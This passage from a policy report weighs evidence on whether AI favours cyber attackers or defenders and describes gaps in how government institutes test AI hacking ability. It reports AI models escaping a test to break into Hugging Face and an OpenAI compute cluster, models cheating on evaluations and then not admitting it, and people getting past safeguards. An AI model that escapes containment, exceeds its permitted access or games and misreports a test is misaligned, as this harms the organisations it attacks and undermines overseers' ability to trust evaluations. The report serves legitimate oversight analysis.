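*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested finding, exploiting and repairing flaws separately. It used 40 real flaws in 25 systems, for which companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 per flaw. Eight AI agents had up to three attempts at each of three tasks. In the *detect* task, an agent had to find a flaw without a description and demonstrate an attack on it. In the *exploit* and *patch* tasks, it received details of the flaw and had to attack or repair it.

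OpenAI's Codex program with the o3 model detected 12.5% of the vulnerabilities, exploited 47.5% and patched 90%. With a simpler program offering only a command line, the same model exploited 37.5% and patched 35%, so changing the tools removed the defensive lead. The researchers suggest that Codex's tools for editing code helped with patching and were less useful for attacks. Codex with o3 also refused 14.1% of the time on safety grounds, which may have lowered its attack score. An attacker might be able to avoid those refusals.

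In *BountyBench*, a patch passed if the software still worked and one known exploit failed. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) examined how often such patches leave the software open to other exploits. At least one other exploit still worked in 92 (about 18%) of the 524 checks where an agent's changes had stopped the original one. Some of those checks were of unfinished work, so the rate for final patches could be lower.

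The same team also tested three AI systems on 209 publicly known memory flaws. Each system had to attack and repair every flaw, using the same crash information. GPT-5.5 successfully attacked 201 flaws and repaired 178, while Claude Opus 4.7 attacked 167 and repaired 120. Both differences were statistically significant. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more flaws than it attacked, 175 to 161, but that difference was not statistically significant.

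| Experiment and system | Attack success | Defence success | How the experiment defined defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balassone and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 54% | At least one flaw patched |
| Balassone and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 24% | Patched, with services intact |
| *BountyBench*, o3 with Codex | 48% | 90% | Known exploit stopped, software working |
| *BountyBench*, o3 with a simple program | 38% | 35% | Known exploit stopped, software working |
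| Heldt and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 84% | Known crash stopped, software builds |
| Heldt and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 96% | 85% | Known crash stopped, software builds |
| Heldt and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 57% | Known crash stopped, software builds |

In the 2026 experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded at 40 more attacks than the older GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs. If newer models generally improve faster at attack than at repair, defence will fall behind even where it is ahead now. But two models are far too few to establish a trend, and the older one was specialised for programming.

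Heldt and colleagues also used five test environments whose flaws and fixes were not public, so a model could not look up the answers. Repair scored higher than attack in two and lower in three. In two of those three, no system earned any credit for repair. The researchers chose software they knew well and scored the two roles by different rules, so the average is weak evidence about software in general.

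In the same paper, the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which a defender changed the code and an attacker then responded. But a round also counted as a win for the attacker if the defender's changes broke the software, and the team reviewed only five rounds closely. The result is better evidence that AI agents often produce bad repairs under pressure than that attackers can get around almost any patch.

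Besides repairing code, defenders can detect intruders and remove them. AISI's simulated networks had nobody doing this. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments that added AI defenders to such networks. AI attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases without the defenders, depending on the setting, and in 0% to 55% with them. In some settings, a smaller model that an organisation could run on its own computers defended as well as a leading model. A high score on an undefended network can therefore greatly overstate the danger to an organisation that monitors its systems, though many smaller organisations may have nobody doing so.

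### What attack and defence cost

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared how much success attackers and defenders achieved for what they spent. The attack test used 39 capture-the-flag puzzles. In the defence test, agents searched computer logs to answer 31 questions about recorded break-ins.

Spending more helped attackers more than defenders. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attack puzzle increased the success rate from 76% to 86%. On the defence task, raising the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question increased the score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The best defenders did well mostly by choosing their searches carefully, and the agents that ran the most searches tended to score lower.

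GPT-5.5 solved attack puzzles for an average of $1.16 each, while Claude Opus 4.8 earned 94% of the defence points for $28.80 in total, or about 31 cents per attempt at a question. These prices don't show that attack is cheaper, because solving a puzzle and answering a question about old logs take different amounts of work. The defence questions had also been public since 2017, and some models could answer many of them without looking at the logs. The prices exclude the time of human analysts, which is probably a large part of the cost of defence.

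Safeguards also distorted the comparison. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the attack puzzles, so its score of zero does not measure its ability. An institute that tested the same model without safeguards might reach the opposite conclusion about which side it helps. Both conclusions could be right, the first for customers and the second for someone who had bypassed the safeguards.

### Evidence from the world in 2026

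Defenders are finding more flaws. Microsoft's November 2026 security release fixed 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). The security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 published vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the 2025 total, and one of its researchers attributed most of the increase to AI.

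Whether this reduces attacks is a harder question. The best evidence comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of them with Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model. The Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

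Attackers do not appear to have exploited the additional flaws. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month, initially 1.4%, fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. This was mostly because the Glasswing firms disclosed more flaws, so it is not clear evidence of a gain for defenders. Mosk calls the decline suggestive and notes that the counts could hide a moderate rise or fall in attacks, but not a doubling.

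If defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of attacks on undisclosed flaws should eventually fall, but it had not fallen by autumn 2026. Mosk argues that attackers had largely prepared those attacks before Glasswing began, so any benefit would take longer to appear. His study supports giving defenders a head start, but it covers a period when only defenders had Mythos, so it cannot show what happens once attackers have an equally capable model.

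Outside researchers who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' software. Some of the fall may continue an earlier trend. If these researchers did shift their work to other firms' software, companies without Mythos benefited from the model indirectly, and no test of the model alone could have revealed that.

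When attackers exploit a flaw, they often do so before a patch exists. They are known to have exploited only 1% to 3% of the flaws that vendors outside China disclosed between January 2024 and March 2026. For those exploited flaws, the median delay between disclosure and the first evidence of an attack was zero days for the Glasswing firms, six days for 26 other large firms and 17 days for the thousands of remaining vendors. These delays mostly predate Mythos, so they serve as a baseline for measuring its effect.

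Installing patches takes much longer. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon on flaws that hackers were already exploiting. Organisations fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days. They left 16% untouched. The number of cases had grown by 78%, and security teams got to a smaller share of them, though they were not working more slowly on the flaws they dealt with.

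Existing data on patching are not enough to determine whether better search helps or hurts defenders in the illustration with 100 flaws. If only the untouched 16% count as unpatched, the number of usable flaws falls from 29 to 22 when both sides find 90% of flaws instead of 50%. If the 74% without a full fix count as unpatched, the number rises from about 44 to 69. The true unpatched share is probably between 16% and 74%, because many organisations had fixed some of their machines.

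Counting unpatched flaws may also understate the problem. Sistany argues that organisations fix the easiest ones first and leave those that involve a system's basic design, which are often the most valuable to attackers, though some programming errors are both easy to fix and very dangerous. A company's list of known but unpatched flaws is itself a valuable target, because an attacker who steals it doesn't have to search for the flaws.

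Patching quickly also carries risks. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others. *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on patches. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a language many websites use, and some systems did not restart properly after organisations fixed the flaws.

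The link to AI is much weaker for the other outages. Microsoft reported a hidden defect in a network fix, JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and the Transportation Department reported that a router had flooded the air traffic control network. The government said there was no sign that the outages were connected or that hackers had caused them. The NSA case is an example of the problem in Balassone and colleagues' matches, where a defender closed a hole and broke the service, but the outages as a group are not evidence that hurried patching is causing widespread failures.

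### The best case for each answer

The argument that AI favours attackers starts from their long-standing advantage of needing only one way in. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts that AI has traditionally helped defenders cope with this but argues that the newest systems could disproportionately help attackers. The 2026 experiments give this some support, because the stronger models were better at attack than repair and extra spending brought more success on attack tasks. Slow patching adds to the attackers' advantage. The main evidence against this view is that exploitation of the Glasswing firms' software did not measurably increase when they disclosed far more flaws.

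Maschmeyer (2025), in *Deception and Detection*, makes the best case that AI favours defenders. He argues that serious cyberattacks require creativity and deception, which are difficult for AI models, while defence depends largely on recognising patterns, which they do well. Large organisations also have the most data for training defensive systems. On this view, AI makes attacks faster but not much more effective, especially for governments that want to reach a particular target without being noticed.

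He illustrates this with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, he writes that Hugging Face detected the models almost instantly with the help of AI, because they had taken 17,600 actions in four days. But the models still got in, and they were trying to cheat on a test, so they may have had little reason to hide. The incident is decent evidence that noisy attacks are detectable, but much weaker evidence that AI cannot learn to avoid detection.

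Maschmeyer also thinks attackers may benefit first, because many organisations will adopt AI defences slowly and attackers can exploit the delay. Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory predicts the same order for a different reason, since defenders benefit most after they have covered nearly all the gaps.

Of the three possibilities, an early advantage for attackers followed by a later one for defenders seems the most plausible, at least for large software companies, which can search their own code with the best models and fix what they find. Hospitals take 491 days on average to install a patch, so there is little reason to expect the later advantage to reach them by itself. AI may favour defenders at the company that writes a program and attackers at the hospital that runs it, so a single answer for "cybersecurity" would be misleading.

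### What a contest would have to score

A government contest could test these answers much more directly if it combined the real software used in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge with the live attacks used in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge.

Attackers should score only for causing harm, such as stealing a marked file or stopping a service; a crash alone would not be enough. Defenders should score for preventing that harm while legitimate users can still do their work. Downtime would count as a loss whether an attacker or a bad patch caused it. Organisers could then report the result in one unit, such as estimated damage in dollars, instead of comparing a percentage of exploits with a percentage of patches.

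The contest would also have to vary how much each side can spend. Testing attackers and defenders with budgets of $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 would produce 16 combinations, which would give a rough map of Garfinkel and Dafoe's function F(A, D). Suppose attackers needed $4,000 for an even chance against a $1,000 defence, but $80,000 against a $10,000 defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe's R, the ratio of defence to attack spending, would fall from 1/4 to 1/8, which would be evidence that higher investment favours defence in that range.

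Patches should take effect after different delays, because a contest in which every patch works immediately measures the balance for an organisation that hardly exists. Organisers could compress time so that one group of defenders waits the equivalent of a few days and another the equivalent of 491. The three answers would then predict different results:

| Answer | Damage as both budgets grow | Effect of slower patching |
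|---|---|---|
| AI favours attackers | Rises throughout | Damage rises faster |
| AI favours defenders | Falls throughout | Damage falls more slowly |
| Attackers first, defenders later | Rises, then falls | The fall comes later, or never |

Organisers would need to run the same matches with older tools and older models to tell whether AI caused the result. None of the experiments above measured the balance without AI, so they show which tasks AI does better but not whether it has changed the balance. Human experts should also take part on both sides, since a person with an AI tool may adapt in ways that an agent alone does not.

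Balassone and colleagues propose some of this, including measurements of how long each side takes and test systems with realistic delays before patches go live. A contest would also need many more matches than theirs. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 40% would require about 350 independent attempts on each side, whereas their experiment had 46. Covering all 16 budget combinations that thoroughly would be expensive, so organisers might run the full number for only a few.

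Even a very good contest would leave out how real criminals choose targets and how quickly real organisations spend money on defence. A government could learn more about both from a trial outside the contest. For example, it could offer AI security tools to a few hundred willing hospitals, choose at random which get them first, and count break-ins and outages in both groups. Anthropic chose the Glasswing firms itself, so Mosk had to rely on comparisons with firms that differed in other ways. Random selection would remove most of that problem, but serious break-ins may be too rare for a small trial to detect a difference.

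### Why biology may differ

Once someone fixes a software flaw, the fix can easily be copied to every machine, which is one reason publishing flaws can help defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cites the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argues that software flaws are hard to keep secret and that knowing about them prompts programmers to fix them.

Nobody can patch the human body this way. Discovering how a virus could become more dangerous protects no one until someone develops, tests, manufactures and distributes a treatment or vaccine. In the illustration with 100 flaws, this is like leaving nearly all of them unpatched, so better search on both sides mainly helps attackers.

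A better AI model may not help defenders enough either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable system for predicting proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

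Attackers in biology have to do difficult physical work, and AI gave beginners little measurable help with the full sequence of laboratory tasks in Active Site's trial. Defenders can also prepare without identifying a particular agent, for instance with better ventilation and protective equipment. But a head start of a few months, which might let a software company fix hundreds of flaws, would rarely be long enough to protect a population against a new disease.

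## What could make the warning come late or not at all?

Defenders' head start begins when testers raise the alarm, so testers need to notice a dangerous ability soon after it appears. Even experts can misjudge when that will happen. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first try. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that that model succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

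AISI published this result in December 2026, but under slightly different conditions it might have had nothing to report.

### Tests that stop too early

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A limit of 50 million tokens would therefore have cut off at least half of its successful runs. The fastest run on Zero Energy cost about $50, or around 22 million tokens at the median run's price per token. AISI would probably have recorded no successes under the limit of 2.5 million tokens it normally sets for hacking puzzles.

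AISI found that the computing a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour network attack test, when allowed fewer than 30 million tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much scores rise with larger compute budgets, using six models from Anthropic and OpenAI and five tests outside computer security.

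| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

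Larger computing budgets raised scores on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro only a little, because the usual budgets for those tests are already large. HealthBench scores barely rose with a budget about 600 times as large. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see what happens. If so, small budgets may hide much more of a model's hacking ability than of its knowledge of biology. McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's results for ten models on capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

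The scoring in this study was generous. A task counted as solved if any of a model's answers was right, and in half of the runs on the five tests, the model was told after each answer whether it was correct. In the runs without this feedback, success rates fell on most tests when the researchers counted only the first or last answer. This generosity seems fair for hacking, because an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit has worked, but it is less fair for medical advice.

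Testers could easily miss that a model has crossed a threshold if they give it too few tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens but might solve 30% with 50 million. AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. At that rate, the model would reach 20% at about 14 million tokens. If the threshold were 20%, a tester who stopped at 10 million would record about 17.5% and give no warning.

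Cost is not a good reason to stop test runs early. In that study, AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,550 per model. Time may be a bigger obstacle. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours. Testers can run several attempts at once, but staff still have to read the transcripts.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, where Barnett works, finds that returns to a larger budget diminish and that scores eventually level off for models from every period it covers. AISI's doubling rule also implies diminishing returns, since each gain of the same size takes twice as much budget as the last. Testers can therefore raise the budget until the score stops rising. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" in this way, and to forecast the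 results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. It also wants evaluators to publish the limits they used, so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that ended too soon.

### Models that outsiders test too late

A generous budget doesn't help if a company has been using a model for months before outsiders test it. Clymer, Duan and colleagues wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) that the British and American institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track those used internally. The institutes have since gained somewhat more access, and by May 2026 CAISI had tested some unreleased models. But AISI's leaders still raised the problem with the prime minister that November, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they warned that companies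 increasingly use their strongest models for months before release and might never release some of them.

A model can do harm before it is released. Unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and also took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

Companies also use unreleased models to build better ones. Inc. Russia, citing the letter, reported that in August 2026 Claude models did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AISI's *Technical primer* warns that automated research could make progress too fast for anyone to measure new abilities in time. Much of the evidence comes from the companies, and AISI acknowledges that it doesn't know when progress will accelerate or by how much.

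Suppose a company's best internal model is four months ahead of the one it sells. Even at the recent pace, with the length of hacking tasks that models can finish doubling every 4.7 months, the internal model could finish tasks about 1.8 times as long. A test of the public model would not reveal that difference.

A model can also improve after its test, as Mythos Preview did in spring 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic gave the improved version to its partners too. Anyone still relying on AISI's April result would probably have underestimated the model those partners were using.

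Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments continuously evaluate the models companies use internally, much as they already evaluate models before release. They also want companies to quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic ability that emerges from AI-accelerated research, and suggest that officials interview or survey technical staff. IFP recommends a law requiring companies to be open about how they manage the risks of automated research and protecting employees who report problems. AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards, which could help with companies that want to cooperate. A company that wanted to conceal an ability could ignore those standards, so the interviews and employee protections are particularly useful.

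### Models and dangers that no test covers

Institutes can miss a dangerous model if its developer doesn't let them test it. In September 2026, press reports suggested that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). By December, AISI had tested two OpenAI models with their safeguards off, so OpenAI had not ended its cooperation for good. AISI also planned to test other companies' models on the Zero Energy range. Until it does, nobody can use the range to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's or Google's.

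Foreign governments have even less reason to volunteer their models. Barnett notes that states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres or classified research programmes, and that smuggled chips are hard to trace because they leave few records. He also thinks a secret programme would have trouble recruiting leading researchers unnoticed, because there are so few of them. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to collect and analyse more information about foreign AI development. This might reveal that a programme exists, but it would rarely provide evidence as precise as a test score.

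Open-weight models are easy to test once they are released, but by then attackers can download them too. If the first model to cross a threshold is open-weight, testing it gives no lead time. Tests of closed models have provided the warning so far, because open models have followed some months later. AISI thinks open-weight models may match the abilities it saw in Zero Energy during 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

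It's harder to test for a danger that nobody has thought of. Tests that rely on planted flaws can miss such dangers, because the organisers can plant only the kinds of flaw they know about. AISI's earlier ranges had planted routes, so a model could succeed by finding and following them. The Zero Energy range had no planted routes, and the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, drawing on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any earlier range. These may have been the first models with the ability, but the earlier ranges also gave models little reason to show it.

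In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A set of puzzles with known answers could not have revealed these weaknesses. The US government learned of them from the companies, which say they reported them promptly but are not publishing exactly when they found them, so outsiders can't work out how much warning the government got.

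One remedy is to give models open-ended goals and have experts study what they do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes an assessment that combined public and private benchmarks with experts' judgement. Experts may notice something that no benchmark was designed to score, though their conclusions are harder to compare across models.

### When every model passes

A test stops being useful once models solve nearly everything in it. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, gave the same single-skill tasks to GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 94%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In finding and exploiting flaws, the scores were 100% and 85%. But on Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, so an official who saw only the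 single-skill results might wrongly conclude that the newer model was a modest improvement.

The next model can't score above 100% on Irregular's two sets, however capable it is. GPT-6.2 Astra has also reached the maximum on the Zero Energy range, with 12 successes in 12 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 74% to 100%. On the scale CAISI uses to compare models, that result would put its ability at least about 180 points above Zero Energy's difficulty, but it sets no upper limit.

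Better elicitation makes tests too easy sooner. AISI could still estimate time horizons for the best models of spring 2026 only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which made the models look weaker. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that without a limit, the models would have solved too much of the test for AISI to calculate the horizons reliably.

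Harder tests would help, but they take time to build. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, it slightly more than doubles during the five months AISI needed to build Zero Energy. Designers therefore have to aim well above the abilities of the models available when they start. AISI thought it had done so. According to Engadget, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." To keep an uninterrupted record, an institute would need to prepare several harder tests at once, including some that no current model can begin to solve.

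Published tests can also end up in models' training data, as happened with the questions about recorded break-ins in the comparison of attack and defence costs. The leak raises scores, which can cause false alarms, but it also gives officials good reason to doubt a genuine high score. Institutes can keep tasks private and build ranges without a planted attack route. These ranges offer some protection because they have no answer key, although a detailed public account of a successful attack could become one.

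### Why a low score is weak reassurance

Leaked answers and cheating make models look more capable than they are. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI found cheating in every model it checked. Most other errors make models look less capable. A tester who allows too few tokens, uses poor tools or receives an outdated version will record a lower score than the best current model could achieve. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

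As with DARPA's contest, a success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. A simple calculation shows how much stronger. Suppose officials think there is an even chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model succeeds in the test 60% of the time, because weak elicitation hides the ability in the other cases. A harmless one appears to succeed 2% of the time, through a leak or undetected cheating. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that the model is dangerous is then

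- after a success: 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.02) ≈ 97%
- after a failure: 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.98) ≈ 29%.

The success makes danger almost certain, but the failure still leaves almost a one in three chance of it. If better elicitation raised the 60% to 95%, the chance of danger after a failure would fall to about 5%. Good elicitation is therefore most useful to officials who want to cite a low score as a reason not to act.

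Errors in the same direction also compound. AISI estimated the best models' time horizon at roughly 2 hours with the small budget and 14 hours with the large one. If a company had an internal model four months ahead, its horizon might be around 25 hours. An official who feared a 20-hour intrusion but knew only the 2-hour figure would see a doubling time of 4.7 months and expect a model that capable in about 16 months, even though the company might already have one.

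### When a test overstates the danger

Laboratory results may exaggerate what attackers can do. The simulated Zero Energy network had automatic security software, but no person or AI was there to respond to an attack. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. A Windows feature that helps protect passwords was off because it worked badly in the simulation. That may matter because the models' goal was to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the first stage of the attack.

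Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

A security team could make a large difference, as the experiments with AI defenders on simulated networks showed. Suppose a team has a 10% chance each hour (also an invented number) of noticing and removing an intruder. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would then finish undetected about 1% of the time. The figure would be about 20% at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, and 57% at its fastest time of 5 hours and 18 minutes. The team might therefore stop nearly all the attacks by one model and far fewer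 of those by the next, even though both models scored 100% on the range.

This assumes that the models don't try to hide. Irregular tested evasion separately and found almost no improvement, from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 52% for GPT-6 Astra. The models had not improved as much at avoiding detection as at breaking into systems, so a score for breaking in can't be used as a measure of evasion.

Attackers also need things that AISI gave the models. They have to get past the safeguards on a commercial model or wait for an open-weight one, and they have to get into the network. Some have evidently overcome similar obstacles, since AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The small effect of AI in Active Site's laboratory trial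 suggests that the obstacles are larger in biology.

Part of the disagreement is about what "hardened" means. In September 2026, Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI then found that the same model could compromise a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings may be right, because the targets and test conditions differed. But a model can meet OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking ability, called Critical, by carrying out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. Whether Zero Energy should trigger that threshold therefore depends largely on what counts as hardened, and OpenAI and the institutes would do well to agree on a definition before the next test.

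AISI plans to improve the range by strengthening the isolation between its parts and testing models from both outside and inside the network. It is also building ranges with active defences, which should give a better idea of the danger to a bank with a security team on duty all night. A hospital with old machines it can't patch and nobody monitoring them is probably an easier target than Zero Energy was.

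## Did governments get a warning in 2025 and 2026, and what did they do with it?

Before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, governments had good evidence that AI's hacking ability was growing quickly, though it was growing faster than that evidence suggested. Companies raised most of the alarms that officials acted on. For example, researchers at Amazon raised the alarm that led the US government to force two models off the market that June.

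### What officials could have known

| Date | Evidence | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Seven AI systems together find 54 of 63 planted flaws in DARPA's final | Government |
| November 2025 | AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can finish doubles every 8 months | Government |
| November 2025 | Anthropic describes an espionage campaign that used its model | Company |
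| February 2026 | AISI's estimate of the doubling time falls to 4.7 months | Government |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, and AISI then publishes its own test results | Company, then government |
| June 2026 | Amazon researchers get past some of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 | Company |
| July 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Companies |
| July 2026 | AISI and CAISI find that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks | Governments |
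| December 2026 | AISI reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network | Government |
| December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic announce weaknesses in widely used cryptography | Companies |

Nobody had set a score at which officials would have to act, so the DARPA result did not oblige them to do anything. DARPA and ARPA-H then offered prizes for getting the repair tools into critical infrastructure. The prizes were a sensible way to use the contest for defence, but the agencies treated the result as a product to distribute rather than a sign of what attackers might soon have.

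In November 2025, Anthropic reported a hacking campaign in which attackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and said it had detected the activity in mid-September. The report was a late warning, since the attacks had already happened. Anthropic also said it had worked with the authorities during its investigation, so some officials probably knew weeks before the public did.

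AISI's trend was the closest thing to a forecast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's tests. By a rough calculation, the best model of April 2026 would have had a horizon of about 28 minutes if horizons doubled every 8 months, or about 40 minutes if they doubled every 4.7 months. AISI estimated that the best models that spring had horizons of roughly two hours. An official who followed the trend would have expected better hacking tools, but not such a large jump.

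The surprise therefore came after the measurements, when Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found severe vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for nearly three decades. The announcement alarmed regulators around the world, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. AISI's tests then gave governments an assessment that did not depend on the company's word. Anthropic also took the most important protective step by choosing to give the model only to selected organisations, but a less cautious company could have put the same model on sale.

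Officials then had a little over three months until 27 July, when Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3, a model testers described in similar terms. The US government spent roughly half of that time deciding on an executive order.

### What Executive Order 14409 does

President Trump was expected to sign an order in May but called off the signing, saying he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The May draft gave the government 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June set the period at 30 days.

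*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how high a model must score to count as a *covered frontier model*. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early.

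Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. This helps defenders, because the partners' head start comes on top of the government's 30 days. The order sets no minimum for that head start, so a developer could release the model to everyone a day after the partners got it.

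A model that crosses the threshold mainly gets a label, which makes it eligible for voluntary access and early sharing. The order does not say what officials should do if the tests alarm them. It also covers only computer security, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory system of licences or clearance for new models. This only stops officials from claiming that the order gives them such a power. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers they have under other laws, which became important ten days later.

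The second section of the order is less discussed but probably matters more for hospitals. It gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 30 days to issue directives and guidance, partly to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a *clearinghouse* with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is meant to stop organisations from duplicating searches for flaws, check the flaws they find, and decide which patches go out first.

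These measures could shorten response times, which testing alone can't do. But the deadline was 2 July, less than four weeks before Moonshot's date for Kimi K3, and the order provided no new money. The Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It was also unclear who would pay for the tools promised to states and local authorities. A hospital that takes 491 days to install a patch usually needs staff and newer machines more than a better list of flaws.

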